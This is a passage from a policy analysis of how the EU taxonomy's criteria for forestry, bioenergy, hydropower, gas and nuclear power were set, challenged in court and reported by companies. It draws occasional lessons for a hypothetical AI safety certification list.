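Parliament and Council could veto the climate act only as a whole. In June 2021 WWF (2021) and other groups wrote to Parliament that the act had good entries for solar power, wind power and zero-emission vehicles, but also unacceptable ones. They asked Parliament to suspend its judgement until the Commission had revealed the remaining criteria. BEUC (2021), the European consumer organisation, wanted Parliament and Council to reject the act so that the Commission could correct it. Rejection would have removed the solar and wind criteria along with the forestry ones, and neither institution objected.

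The EU treaties allow lawmakers to delegate only the non-essential elements of a law to the Commission. Austria argued that nuclear power was too political to count as non-essential, but the General Court disagreed, as Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy and natural gas* explains. So the Commission can be left to decide a question that bitterly divides Europe's governments.

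Delegating the criteria still makes sense, because they run to hundreds of pages, need regular revision, and contain too many thresholds for a legislature to debate each one. A legislature would probably have to delegate an AI safety list for the same reasons. To limit the drawbacks, it could require a separate act for each group of activities, so that members could reject one without losing the others.

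### Bioenergy and the rulings of September 2025

Bioenergy means burning wood, crops or waste for energy. Burning releases carbon that new plants can absorb, which is why supporters count bioenergy as renewable. When the fuel is wood, the carbon stays in the air for the decades it takes new trees to grow.

The Commission's main requirement for both bioenergy and forestry was compliance with the EU's Renewable Energy Directive, according to Agence Europe's *NGO coalition sues European Commission over inclusion of bioenergy in EU taxonomy*. The EU was already revising that directive amid criticism of its standards, and the Commission promised to review the taxonomy criteria afterwards. ECOS (2021), an NGO that works on environmental standards, said the result contradicted clear scientific evidence from members of both the Platform and the earlier expert group.

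Relying on existing law makes the criteria easier to apply because companies already keep the paperwork. It also weakens the requirement that a contribution be "substantial". If a power company can qualify largely by following rules that already bind it, it is being rewarded for compliance. An AI safety list would have the same weakness if it accepted any developer that followed an existing safety standard.

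ClientEarth, an environmental law group, challenged the criteria for bioenergy and for making basic organic chemicals and plastics. The General Court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025, the same day it rejected Austria's action over gas and nuclear power. Brick Court Chambers' *General Court concludes that burning wooden biomass and manufacturing virgin plastic feedstock* (2025) describes the judgment as setting a lower threshold for "conclusive scientific evidence" than the words might suggest, and as letting the Commission leave out a product's later life cycle where it is difficult to model. A barrister from the chambers acted for ClientEarth, so this is the losing side's summary, but it seems fair. The judgment leaves the drafters plenty of room under two of the regulation's strictest-sounding requirements.

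The same court dismissed a third case that day, about wind power. According to Linklaters, several NGOs complained that the Commission had set no carbon dioxide limit for wind farms and had used descriptions instead of numbers. The judges again deferred to the Commission. Their deference protected the wind power entry, which most experts would defend, along with entries that many experts would not.

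Robin Wood's case also covered bioenergy from forests, and that part failed too. Reuters reported that the judges said the Commission could not be faulted for declining to align the criteria with the Paris climate agreement beyond what EU law requires.

### Hydropower

Eurelectric (2020), which represents European electricity companies, warned that hydropower risked being classed as unsustainable unless the Commission substantially changed the draft criteria. It argued that hydropower balances the fluctuations of wind and solar power and that controlling the flow of water helps to counter droughts and floods, benefits that an emissions limit does not measure.

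The adopted criteria let a plant avoid the 100-gram limit by either of the two routes described earlier. The route for plants with a high power density has a physical rationale, since a small reservoir that drives a powerful plant floods less vegetation per unit of electricity. The Commission's impact assessment includes a chart of International Hydropower Association data on emissions and power density, so officials had the industry's own figures.

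The expert group expected carbon limits like the 100-gram one to fall towards zero by 2050, and it recommended a schedule of cuts for many of them so that investors could plan ahead. The adopted hydropower criteria include the 100-gram limit but no schedule for lowering it, so dam owners don't know when to expect cuts or how large they will be. The Commission can still lower the limit when it reviews the criteria, but each cut will need a new political decision.

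### Farming, shipping and aviation

The expert group wrote criteria for perennial crops, other crops and livestock. The European Commission's *Annex I* (2020), a draft restricted to people with a "need to know", still opens with crops, but the annex that the Commission adopted in 2021 opens with forestry and has no farming chapter. WWF and its allies told Parliament that, after intense negotiations, the Commission had split the climate act into three parts and left agriculture for later. The Commission said it left farming out because the EU was still negotiating its farm subsidy rules.

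The Platform on Sustainable Finance's *Part B* (2022) again proposed criteria for animal and crop production, but the version of the climate annex in force in January 2023 still left out agriculture and began with forestry. Leaving a sector out avoids giving a green label to bad farming, but it also means that a farmer who cuts emissions deeply cannot earn one.

The Commission itself added criteria for sea shipping, with the planned end date described earlier. The expert group had written criteria for boats on inland waterways but none for ships at sea. The group had no chapter on aviation either, and the Commission added aviation to the list in 2023. The group had not advised against either addition, but both show that officials could extend the list well beyond the activities the original experts had studied.

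### How far the final criteria moved

| Activity | Expert group's advice | Commission's final text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest management | Own criteria; ECOS says the experts' evidence contradicts the final text | A management plan and any improvement on business as usual | Looser, by the critics' account |
| Bioenergy | Same objection from ECOS | Mainly compliance with existing EU law | Looser, by the critics' account |
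| Hydropower | 100 grams, with carbon limits falling towards zero by 2050 | 100 grams or one of two alternatives, with no path downwards | Looser over time |
| Crops and livestock | Criteria for three activities | No entry | Left out |
| Sea shipping | No criteria | Temporary criteria | Added |
| Aviation | No criteria | Entry added in 2023 | Added |
| Cement clinker | 0.766 tonnes of CO2e per tonne | 0.722 tonnes of CO2e per tonne | Tighter |

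In at least one case, the Commission made a test stricter than the experts had proposed. The experts had based their limit for clinker, the main ingredient of cement, on an existing benchmark from the EU's carbon market. The Commission used newer data on the most efficient plants, which lowered the limit by about 6%, though few people outside the industry noticed.

The cement case is useful because the famous disputes are a biased sample. Campaigners publicise criteria that get weaker, but they have nothing to protest about when an update makes a limit slightly stricter. The case also suggests why some criteria held up better than others. Cement makers already reported their emissions under the carbon market, so officials could update the limit from data. Forestry had no comparable figure, which left much more to negotiation. AI safety research is much more like forestry than cement in this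 respect.

### The NGOs leave the Platform

On the day the Commission announced the climate criteria, five organisations suspended their work on the Platform: BEUC, ECOS, WWF, Transport & Environment and BirdLife. BirdLife objected in *EU legislation to prevent greenwashing becomes ultimate greenwashing tool* (2021) that the criteria treated logging and the burning of trees and crops as contributing substantially to climate goals without significantly harming biodiversity. ECOS asked for formal talks on governance rules to stop political and individual interests from overriding the science.

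The Platform's chair then wrote to the Commission asking for reassurance. BEUC said the reply made encouraging commitments on the Platform's independence, credibility and transparency, and the five organisations resumed work around 1 June 2021. These commitments concerned procedure and left the criteria unchanged. The Commission formally adopted the criteria three days later.

The truce lasted about fifteen months. All five NGOs resigned in September 2022, after a law had included gas and nuclear power in the taxonomy. In a joint statement, BEUC's *NGOs walk out of expert Taxonomy group over lack of independence* (2022), they accused the Commission of interfering politically in the Platform's work and of repeatedly ignoring its recommendations on forestry, bioenergy, gas and nuclear power without sound scientific reasons. Mathilde Crêpy of ECOS said, "We cannot legitimise the Taxonomy with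 our presence in the Platform".

The members who resigned denied the Commission their endorsement, but they also lost their place in the expert discussions of drafts. The Commission could carry on with the members who stayed. The same could happen with an AI safety list, since a panel can lose its independent members and still be called an expert panel.

### Lobbying and political judgement

The campaigners think powerful interests overruled the experts. Kohan (2021), in *BirdLife resumes activities in EU Commission's Platform on Sustainable Finance*, blames heavy lobbying by member states and economic interests, and BEUC makes a similar charge. Some evidence supports them. The forestry and bioenergy criteria rely heavily on what EU law already allowed, the scrutiny board had to press officials to explain why they departed from the advice, and four individual experts signed the protest letter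 alongside the five NGOs.

But nearly all the testimony about pressure comes from the side that lost, and none of it links a specific change to a specific lobbyist. Companies also sat on the expert bodies from the start, so the disputes were partly between groups that had reached a compromise there and groups that hoped to get a better one from politicians.

A defender of the Commission could reply that many of these questions depended on values rather than science, such as whether to spare small forest owners a costly analysis or whether to judge farms before settling their subsidies. Governments have a mandate from voters, which the experts lacked, and they could have vetoed the result.

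This argument is right about many of the questions, but it overrates how the Commission answered them. How long a new forest takes to reabsorb the carbon from burnt wood is a factual question that a government's mandate doesn't help to answer. The absence of a veto is also weak evidence of consent, because an act can survive in the Council with the support of eight governments. The regulation requires criteria to rest on conclusive scientific evidence, so the Commission had to defend its political choices as technical ones. It could hardly say that it had accepted a weaker test to protect rural jobs, even if that would have been a respectable reason.

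An AI safety list would also mix scientific and political questions. Researchers can best judge whether a test can detect a model that deceives its developers. Legislators should decide how much risk the public ought to bear, and whether taxpayers should subsidise very rich companies to reduce it. The law creating the list could require officials to publish the experts' advice before any politician revises it, and to state whether each departure from that advice is for scientific or political reasons.

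## How gas and nuclear power came onto the list

The Commission left gas and nuclear power out of the climate criteria it adopted in 2021 and promised to deal with them later. On 9 March 2022 it adopted the Complementary Climate Delegated Act, formally Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1214, which has applied since 1 January 2023. The act adds three nuclear and three gas activities to the list as transitional activities, the category for work that has no feasible low-carbon alternative yet.

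Nuclear plants emit almost no greenhouse gas, so people argued mainly about accidents and radioactive waste, which fall under the harm test. Gas plants emit a lot, so the main question was whether they make a substantial contribution to climate goals.

### Nuclear power and the harm test

The Technical Expert Group considered nuclear power for its final report of March 2020. It found clear evidence that nuclear power could contribute substantially to cutting emissions, but it could not determine whether nuclear power passed the harm test. The main obstacle was high-level waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. No country had opened a permanent underground store for it, so the experts had no operating record to examine. They did not recommend listing nuclear power at that stage and asked for a fuller study by specialists.

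TRT World's *EU ‘greenwashes’ gas and nuclear*, a news report on the later vote in Parliament, describes this as a recommendation to exclude nuclear power because it fails the harm test. That is an overstatement, because the group had not reached a conclusion either way. The immediate effect was still to exclude nuclear power, since an activity without criteria cannot qualify.

The Commission gave the further study to its own Joint Research Centre. In a report of nearly 400 pages, published in March 2021, the centre followed nuclear power from uranium mining to waste disposal and compared it with other ways of making electricity. It found no scientific evidence that nuclear power does more harm to people or the environment than the technologies already on the list. It relied on broad agreement among specialists that disposing of nuclear waste deep underground is safe.

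Two expert groups then reviewed the study. Radiation-protection specialists appointed under the Euratom Treaty, the EU's nuclear energy treaty, broadly endorsed the findings. SCHEER, the Commission's scientific committee on health, environmental and emerging risks, was more critical. It objected that doing no more harm than other technologies is a different standard from doing no significant harm. It also doubted that regulation would be enough to prevent damage in every case, particularly from uranium mining outside Europe.

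SCHEER was right about the standard, because the regulation's harm test depends on an activity's own effects on water, wildlife and so on, regardless of whether a rival has the same effects. The comparison is still a useful check on consistency, since it would be odd to accept the risks of large dams and reject smaller risks from reactors. But it can't show that either dams or reactors pass the test.

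This matters for an AI safety list because officials would be tempted to judge a new activity against those already listed. If they had accepted one weak method of testing models, supporters of any method no worse than it would have a good claim to the same treatment.

Critics also pointed out that the Joint Research Centre does nuclear research under the Euratom programme. That is a reason for outside review, which the Commission obtained, but it doesn't show that the findings were wrong. Few people understand reactor waste well without having worked in or around the nuclear industry, just as few understand frontier AI models without having worked with the companies that build them.

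### The nuclear criteria

| Activity | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developing advanced reactors that produce minimal waste | None |
| Building new plants with the best available technology | Construction permit by 2045 |
| Extending the life of existing plants | Approval by 2040 |

A new nuclear plant's life-cycle emissions must stay below 100 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, a limit reactors meet easily. The conditions on waste are harder to meet. The country where the plant stands must have funds set aside for managing waste and dismantling reactors, and must already have working disposal sites for low-level and intermediate-level waste. It also needs a documented plan, with detailed steps, to have a disposal site for high-level waste operating by 2050. From 2025, the criteria also require fuel that better withstands an accident.

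Some of these conditions are outside the company's control. An operator with an excellent safety record cannot qualify in a country whose government has no waste plan, while a less careful operator in a country with a plan might meet this condition.

The condition on high-level waste is also a promise. A company could get a permit in 2030, raise the money, and run its reactor for years before anyone knew whether the disposal site would open on time. If the site opened late, the reactor could lose its taxonomy alignment, but the waste would exist and the investors would already have supplied the money. A government that accepted a similar promise in exchange for an AI tax credit could at least withhold part of the credit until the company delivered.

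### The gas criteria and the 20-year budget

A gas power station can qualify under the ordinary limit of 100 grams per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle, but in practice it would need carbon capture or a cleaner fuel. The 2022 act therefore adds a second route for plants that receive their construction permit by the end of 2030. Such a plant must satisfy one of two emissions limits:

- direct emissions below 270 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour; or
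- yearly direct emissions that average no more than 550 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years.

It must also meet several other conditions:

- It replaces an existing plant that burns coal, oil or another solid or liquid fossil fuel, and its capacity is at most 15% larger.
- It cuts emissions by at least 55% over its lifetime compared with the plant it replaces.
- The owner has compared it with renewable alternatives, and these could not supply the power.
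- The owner has built it to run on renewable or low-carbon gas and has committed to switching completely by the end of 2035.
- If the country still burns coal for energy, its government has committed to phasing it out.

An ordinary gas plant, which only makes electricity, cannot meet the 270-gram limit, so its only realistic way to qualify is the yearly budget. Burning natural gas releases roughly 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat. A modern plant that converts 57% of that heat into electricity therefore emits about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity. To get down to 270 grams, it would have to convert about three quarters of the heat, which no plant that only makes electricity can do.

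Suppose the plant emits 350 grams, or 0.35 kilograms, per kilowatt-hour. Dividing 550 by 0.35 gives about 1,570 hours a year at full power, or roughly 18% of the year's 8,760 hours. That suits a plant that runs mainly when there is little wind or sun.

But the limit is an average over 20 years. The total budget is 11,000 kilograms per kilowatt, enough to run the plant for about 31,400 hours. The owner could run it for 5,000 hours a year for the first six years and about 100 hours a year for the remaining fourteen. The switch to cleaner gas makes heavy early use more attractive. A plant that opened at the start of 2026 and changed to hydrogen at the end of 2035 would have no direct carbon emissions after that, so it could use the whole budget in its first ten years. That allows about 3,140 hours a year, twice the 20-year average.

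Running the plant more in its early years does not raise its total emissions, and for carbon dioxide the total matters much more than the year of release. But nobody can confirm the average until the 20 years are over, so the Commission requires an independent verifier to check each year whether the plant is on a credible path to meeting it. This check is sensible, but a plant that has run heavily for six years because it plans to switch to hydrogen may look credible until it becomes clear that the hydrogen is not available.

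Both limits also cover only direct emissions, so they exclude methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. If 2% of the gas escaped on its way to the plant in this example, the leak would add roughly 75 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, measured by methane's warming effect over a century. A hydropower operator relying on the 100-gram limit, by contrast, has to count life-cycle emissions.

### The Platform's objections

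The Commission sent its draft to the Platform on Sustainable Finance and to national experts on 31 December 2021. It asked for replies by 12 January, then extended the deadline to 21 January.

The Platform replied that the draft did not fit the regulation. Its members kept 100 grams as the limit for electricity that contributes substantially to climate goals, and they argued that a gas plant emitting up to 270 grams would not be green at any point in its life. The harm test already used 270 grams as its limit, so the Commission was in effect treating plants that merely passed that test as making a substantial contribution.

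The Platform objected that the criteria for nuclear power did not ensure that plants would avoid significant harm, and that a plant permitted in 2045 would start too late to help much with the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050. Most members saw a serious risk to the credibility of the whole taxonomy. Some suggested putting such activities in a separate category for investments that are better than what they replace but aren't green.

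That suggestion was a good one, since a gas plant that replaces a coal plant cuts emissions. The taxonomy had only one label, so it could only give the gas plant the same label as a wind farm. An AI safety list with a single label would have the same problem with a safeguard that is better than nothing but far from adequate.

The Commission agreed the text in principle on 2 February 2022, less than two weeks after the Platform replied. It had loosened the draft in at least one respect, by removing two intermediate targets for gas plants. The draft had required the plants to burn 30% low-carbon gas by 2026 and 55% by 2030, on the way to the full switch in 2035.

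### The case for inclusion and the governments behind it

Supporters of nuclear power argued that a country cannot run on wind and solar power alone. Reactors supply electricity around the clock with almost no emissions, and supporters said that neither batteries nor any other clean source could yet do so on the scale Europe needed. Ten member states, led by France, made this case publicly in October 2021. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, and President Emmanuel Macron pressed for their inclusion in the taxonomy.

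Supporters of gas argued that it could replace the coal that several countries still burned. ESG Post's *Austria loses EU court fight over ‘green’ label for gas and nuclear* reports that Poland and Bulgaria wanted gas on the list to support their move away from coal. A typical coal plant emits around 900 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so replacing it with a gas plant that emits 350 grams cuts direct emissions by about 61%. TRT World reported that a spokesman for German chancellor Olaf Scholz called gas "an important bridging technology".

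These arguments are serious, but they support building the plants more than they support calling them sustainable. Poland might well need gas to maintain its electricity supply while it closes coal plants. A government can permit and pay for such a plant without a green label, and the taxonomy does not forbid investment in unlisted activities. Supporters replied that a project left off the list would have more trouble borrowing, which assumes that the label affects the cost of capital.

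Opposition to gas and nuclear power was divided. Germany, Austria, Luxembourg, Denmark and Portugal rejected nuclear power. Austria, Spain and Denmark objected to gas, which Germany wanted. Because the Commission put both into one act, Germany could not veto nuclear power without also vetoing gas.

Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, described the outcome as a bargain in which France accepted the gas that Germany wanted and Germany accepted the nuclear power that France wanted. His account fits the act, which covers both, but no document shows that the two governments agreed such a deal. They could have reached the same result by each declining to block the other. A legislature could prevent this kind of trade in an AI safety list by voting on unrelated activities separately.

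### The vote of 6 July 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine after the Commission agreed on the act in February but before it formally adopted the act in March. Opponents thought the invasion made a green label for gas look even worse, because much of Europe's gas came from Russia. It also gave supporters of nuclear power another reason to want electricity that didn't depend on Russian gas.

In June 2022, Parliament's economic and environment committees voted 76 to 62 to object to the act. When the full Parliament voted on 6 July, 278 members supported the objection, 328 opposed it and 33 abstained. A veto needed 353 votes, a majority of all 705 members, so the objection was 75 votes short.

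The objectors lost even among those who voted, so the requirement for an absolute majority did not decide the result. This is better evidence of political support than an unused veto usually provides, although members voted on gas and nuclear power together and many might have voted differently on each. Opponents in the Council also fell short of the majority they needed, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service.

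### What counts of lobbying can prove

Greenpeace blamed "backroom dealing" on behalf of the gas and nuclear industries. Leonore Gewessler, then Austria's climate minister, feared that the EU would serve the gas and nuclear lobby. To support such charges, Reclaim Finance, a French campaign group, published a count in 2021 of the lobbyists, money and meetings behind the two fuels, and Greenpeace later counted Russian energy companies' contacts with the Commission.

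Counts of this kind rely mainly on the EU's transparency register, where organisations that lobby the EU declare how many people they employ to do so and roughly how much they spend on it each year. Commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of the Commission's departments also had to publish their meetings with lobbyists and briefly describe the subject. A researcher picks out the organisations with an interest in gas or nuclear power and adds up their entries.

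This method can show who had access and resources, but it is a much less reliable measure of effort on one law. An energy company declares a single figure for all its EU lobbying, so a declared €3 million might include €2 million or €20,000 spent on the taxonomy. The records at the time also left out meetings with most junior officials, who often write the first drafts, and with national governments in Paris, Berlin or Warsaw, where lobbying on gas and nuclear power may well have mattered most.

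Even a complete count of meetings would not prove influence, because companies lobby hardest when they expect to lose, and officials may meet them often and still refuse their requests. Counts of submissions don't prove influence either. Industry sent half the replies to the expert group's first consultation on climate mitigation, but the group still recommended a 100-gram limit that ordinary gas plants could not meet.

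Comparing what someone asked for with what changed is more useful than counting meetings, because it links a particular request to a particular edit. In January 2022 the German government told the Commission that the intermediate targets for low-carbon gas were unrealistic, and the Commission then removed them. This is still not proof, because gas companies and other governments wanted the same change and the Commission may have found the argument convincing.

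Much of the pressure seems to have been fairly open. Macron campaigned for nuclear power in public, and Germany made its request in an official reply. A rule requiring companies to disclose every meeting about an AI safety list would be worthwhile, but it would not reveal the influence of a government that had already decided to protect its own AI industry.

### Austria's case and how closely the judges looked

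Austria asked the EU General Court to annul the act in October 2022, with Luxembourg's support. Nine governments, including France, Poland and Finland, joined the case on the Commission's side. *République d'Autriche c. Commission, T-625/22* (2026), a case note by the French climate-litigation group Notre Affaire à Tous, lists sixteen grounds of challenge, eight on nuclear power and eight on gas that largely repeated them. The Court rejected all sixteen on 10 September 2025.

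The judges gave the Commission broad discretion, as they later did with the forestry criteria, and did not decide for themselves whether gas and nuclear power are sustainable. They asked only whether the Commission had made a "manifest error of assessment", a test described by the energy-law specialists de Hauteclocque and Huhta (2025) in *An overview of recent energy case law from the CJEU*. Austria therefore had to show that the Commission's view was clearly wrong, which is much harder than showing that another view was better.

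According to Notre Affaire à Tous, the judges rejected Austria's scientific arguments. When Austria cited experts who disagreed with the Commission, the judges treated this as a difference of opinion that the Commission was entitled to resolve. They also often found too little evidence for the future dangers Austria described. For example, they dismissed as too speculative its argument that more frequent droughts would affect nuclear plants, which need water for cooling.

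Such restraint makes sense because judges lack engineering expertise and would probably do a worse job than the Commission of setting emissions limits. But the standard is hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle, under which doubt about harm should count against an activity. In court, doubt helped the Commission, because Austria had to prove its case and couldn't do so with uncertain science. The Commission therefore has to apply precaution when it writes the criteria, since a court is unlikely to do so afterwards.

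### What counts as conclusive evidence

Austria also argued that the evidence on nuclear safety and waste was not the "conclusive scientific evidence" that the regulation requires. The judges disagreed. According to Deutscher Bundestag, they reasoned that the Commission must base its risk assessment on conclusive evidence but does not have to prove that an activity carries no risk, because zero risk does not exist in practice.

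*EU Energy Case Law Update* (2025), a briefing by the Irish law firm Philip Lee, adds that conclusive evidence does not require scientific unanimity, strict numerical thresholds or data on every contingency. It attributes this to the Austrian judgment, while De Hauteclocque and Huhta attribute much the same reading to the Court's same-day rulings on bioenergy and wind power. Brick Court Chambers advises reading the Austrian and bioenergy judgments together, so the difference in attribution probably has little practical effect.

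After these rulings, "conclusive" means something closer to "good enough for a reasonable regulator". Researchers agree on much less in AI safety, so lawmakers there would do better to specify the evidence they want, such as an independent replication of a test or a published account of how often the test fails.

The Court also limited what the Commission had to consider. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), says the Commission did not have to consider uranium mining and enrichment, which happen before the plant generates electricity. Nor did it have to consider war, sabotage or the spread of nuclear weapons. Linklaters reports that the same reasoning covered methane leaks from gas supply. The Commission could also rely on existing reactor safety rules without requiring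 stricter ones.

These limits keep an assessment manageable, but they can exclude the most important risk from it. An AI developer may follow every rule while training a model that someone else later steals or uses to attack a hospital. If the law creating an AI safety list did not explicitly mention theft and misuse, officials could probably leave them out of the assessment, and a court that reasoned this way would allow the omission.

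### Whether nuclear power can be transitional

Austria argued that the transitional category was meant for carbon-intensive activities and so could not include nuclear power, which is already low-carbon. The judges held instead that the category covers any activity for which no feasible low-carbon alternative is available on a sufficient scale. They accepted the Commission's view that renewables could not yet meet demand continuously and reliably.

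This reading adds security of supply to a test whose text mentions only technological and economic feasibility. The judges based it on the EU treaties, which make secure energy supplies a goal of energy policy. The reading makes some sense, since a power source that fails on still winter nights can't fully replace one that doesn't. But it also widens the category, because supporters of almost any technology can name something that a cleaner rival does less well.

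Transitional activities must also avoid locking in carbon-intensive assets. Austria argued that reactors take so long to build and pay off that they would still be running well after 2050. The judges replied that this rule does not apply to reactors because, even if they were locked in, they are not carbon-intensive. They deferred to the Commission on the concern that nuclear investment would slow down renewables. The Commission had cited research suggesting it would not.

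For gas, the judges accepted a gradual approach of cutting emissions in stages while keeping supplies secure. A transitional activity has to match the best performance in its sector, and Austria argued that the gas limits did not. According to Notre Affaire à Tous, the judges ruled that plants with pollution-reducing equipment that others lack cannot set the standard for best performance. That would presumably exclude plants with carbon capture from the comparison. This is one of the weaker parts of the judgment, since equipment is often what makes a plant the best in its sector.

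### Whether the Commission exceeded its powers

Austria argued that the decision on nuclear power was too political to delegate to the Commission. The Court rejected this because it took a narrow view of the essential elements that lawmakers must settle themselves: the taxonomy's environmental objectives, its general conditions for sustainability and its requirements for the criteria. Choosing particular activities is not an essential element, so the Commission can do it.

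Deutscher Bundestag explains that the treaty reserves essential matters for lawmakers, and that a question can be highly controversial politically without being essential in this sense. The judges also noted that lawmakers had expressly excluded only electricity from solid fossil fuels, and could have excluded nuclear power or gas too if they had wanted to.

*Eiropas Savienības Vispārējā tiesa nesaskata pārkāpumu*, a Latvian case note from Riga Graduate School of Law, explains that the judges also gave a practical reason. A legislature can't be expected to name every existing or planned technology, because the law would soon be out of date. This is persuasive for new kinds of solar panel but less so for nuclear power, which had been generating electricity in Europe for more than sixty years when lawmakers passed the regulation. They knew nuclear power was controversial and left the question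 open, and the Court's reading allowed them to avoid an argument they could have settled themselves.

Notre Affaire à Tous finds the Court very protective of the Commission. *EU Court ruling on Taxonomy sets dangerous precedent for sustainable finance* (2025), a press release from the European renewable energy federation EREF, calls the ruling a serious blow to the credibility of sustainable finance and to democratic lawmaking. EREF is not a neutral source, since its members compete with gas and nuclear power for investment. Its complaint about democracy also goes too far, because elected members of Parliament could have rejected the act and most of those who voted chose not to.

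If legislators want to keep some kind of work, such as research that makes models more capable, off an AI safety list, they should write the exclusion into the law, as the EU did with coal, and not expect a court to infer it later.

### The appeal and the remaining cases

Austria appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power*, Austria argues mainly that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission broke important procedural rules when it adopted the act, and that the Commission decided matters reserved for lawmakers. The appeal is limited to points of law, so Austria cannot reargue the science. As of October 2026, no ruling is known.

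Environmental groups brought their own cases in April 2023, after the Commission refused their requests to review the act. Energy Connects' *Nuclear, Gas Win EU Court Boost in Blow to Green Groups* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes a challenge by Greenpeace to the inclusion of both fuels and one by ClientEarth and WWF to the inclusion of gas. Neither case is known to have been decided. The General Court's reasoning on gas makes both harder to win, although an Austrian victory on the standard of review would help the groups considerably.

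A member of the European Parliament also sued, arguing that the Commission had bypassed his rights as a legislator. The General Court dismissed his case in 2023 without considering the substance, because he had no standing to bring it.

Dassault Aviation, a French maker of business jets, had more success. In June 2026 the General Court ruled in favour of the company, which the Commission had excluded from the transitional criteria for aircraft manufacturing. The Commission had compared the carbon dioxide that different forms of transport emit per passenger-kilometre. *EU green taxonomy* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, lists several faults in this reasoning: the measure does not appear in the regulation, it concerns flying aircraft rather than making them, and the Commission had ignored the jets' ability to use sustainable fuel.

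The judges also doubted that other transport was a real alternative to a business jet, given the differences in speed and flexibility. They had reasoned similarly about renewables and nuclear power. Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, says that the Court found a manifest error and that the ruling opens the way for more challenges by companies.

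The judgment shows that a challenger can meet the standard of review, at least when officials use a measure the law doesn't provide for. But in the main taxonomy rulings so far, Austria and three sets of environmental groups failed to get activities removed or criteria tightened, while a company got an exclusion annulled. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the legal arguments differed. Still, a company that loses a label can point to its own loss, while the harm from a label given too freely is spread across the public. A tax credit would add to this imbalance, because a company refused the credit could sue for a sum of money.

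### What changed in reported investment

The 2022 act required companies to report their gas and nuclear activities in separate tables, so that investors who disagreed with the label could exclude those activities from the total. The tables show how much gas and nuclear add to a company's aligned share, but not how much investment the label caused.

Suppose a utility spends €10 billion a year on new plant and equipment, including €2 billion on wind farms and €3 billion on extending the life of its reactors. Before the act applied, 20% of its capital expenditure counted as aligned. If the reactor work meets all the criteria, the share rises to 50% with no extra investment. Comparing aligned shares before and after 2023 would therefore exaggerate the act's effect on investment.

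In November 2023, after nuclear power joined the list, the French state-owned utility EDF raised €1 billion through a green bond for its existing French reactors. But EDF had begun its programme to extend the reactors' lives years earlier, so it would probably have done much of this work with ordinary borrowing. To measure the listing's effect, one would need to know whether the bond was cheaper than EDF's other debt and whether EDF did more work as a result.

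No known study has measured how much gas or nuclear investment the inclusion caused. Even after the 2025 judgment, both sides were mostly describing what might happen. Energy Connects reported activists' fears that the two industries would gain access to billions of euros in state aid and cheaper private finance, while Linklaters told businesses that alignment "may provide easier access" to sustainable finance.

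## What companies and banks have reported

Companies have reported more than €1.2 trillion of taxonomy-aligned capital investment since 2021, according to Commission figures that The Brussels Times published in October 2026. More than €320 billion of it dates from 2025. The energy sector had the largest share, mainly because of electricity providers.

The yearly figures up to 2024 come from a European Commission factsheet, *The EU Taxonomy's uptake on the ground* (2025), which also covers some companies in Norway, Switzerland and the UK.

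| Financial year | Aligned capital expenditure | Share of spending by companies with any eligible spending | Share of spending by companies with any aligned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €191bn | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| 2023 | €278bn | 22.5% | 30.2% |
| 2024 | €273bn | 22.7% | 31.0% |

Adding €320 billion for 2025 gives about €1.06 trillion, roughly €140 billion short of the headline total, and the difference seems to have no public explanation. Other counts also differ. In a draft law, the European Commission (2025) put the 2023 figure at €250 billion. The Platform on Sustainable Finance counted €313 billion for 2025, from 553 reporting entities, according to ECO's *Investimento verde na indústria nacional cresce 71% em 2025* (2026). Given these discrepancies, a change of less than about a tenth may not mean much.

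The Platform's count for 2025 is also the most detailed by sector. Electricity made up 46% of aligned investment, manufacturing 25%, transport services 18% and buildings 5%.

### Eligible and aligned shares

The aligned share depends heavily on what companies measure. In 2024 it was 22.7% for capital expenditure, 15.3% for operating expenditure and 11.2% for turnover. Companies may be buying greener assets than the ones they already run. The mix of industries also matters, because electricity companies spend a lot on equipment for every euro of sales and so count for more in the capital expenditure figure.

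Differences between sectors are larger still. KPMG's *Between regulation and reality* (2025) gives real estate the highest average eligible share, at 97% of turnover and 98% of capital expenditure. Almost everything a property company does is on the list, however energy-efficient its buildings are. Utilities had the highest average aligned share, at 47% of turnover and 80% of capital expenditure.

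In 2024, 1,303 companies reported some eligible capital expenditure, but 644 of them reported that none of it was aligned. These 644 seem to be the smaller investors, since the Commission's percentages imply that they account for only about a quarter of the 1,303 companies' spending.

A company's aligned share can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to how green its projects are. VINCI's *EU Taxonomy reporting tables* for 2025 show that the French construction and infrastructure group's aligned capital expenditure rose 46%, from €1.35 billion to €1.98 billion, while the aligned share of its total capital expenditure almost tripled, from 12% to 33%. This implies that the total fell from about €11 billion to €6 billion, which explains most of the rise in the share.

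### Whether the list caused the investment

As with gas and nuclear power, the reports cannot show how much of this investment the list caused. Electricity companies had other reasons to build wind and solar farms, including subsidies, carbon prices and cheaper solar panels, and the reports contain no comparison group.

Some of the growth may reflect companies learning to report rather than new investment. Between 2022 and 2023, aligned capital expenditure rose by €87 billion, but the number of companies reporting any also rose, from 581 to 718. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found problems with early reports. Its *Results of a fact finding exercise on corporate reporting practices* (2023) found that 30% of the companies sampled had altered the mandatory templates or not fully completed them.

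Morningstar Sustainalytics' *EU Taxonomy Reporting Review* covers more than 1,300 non-financial companies. It found no increase in average alignment, although the companies reported large sums.

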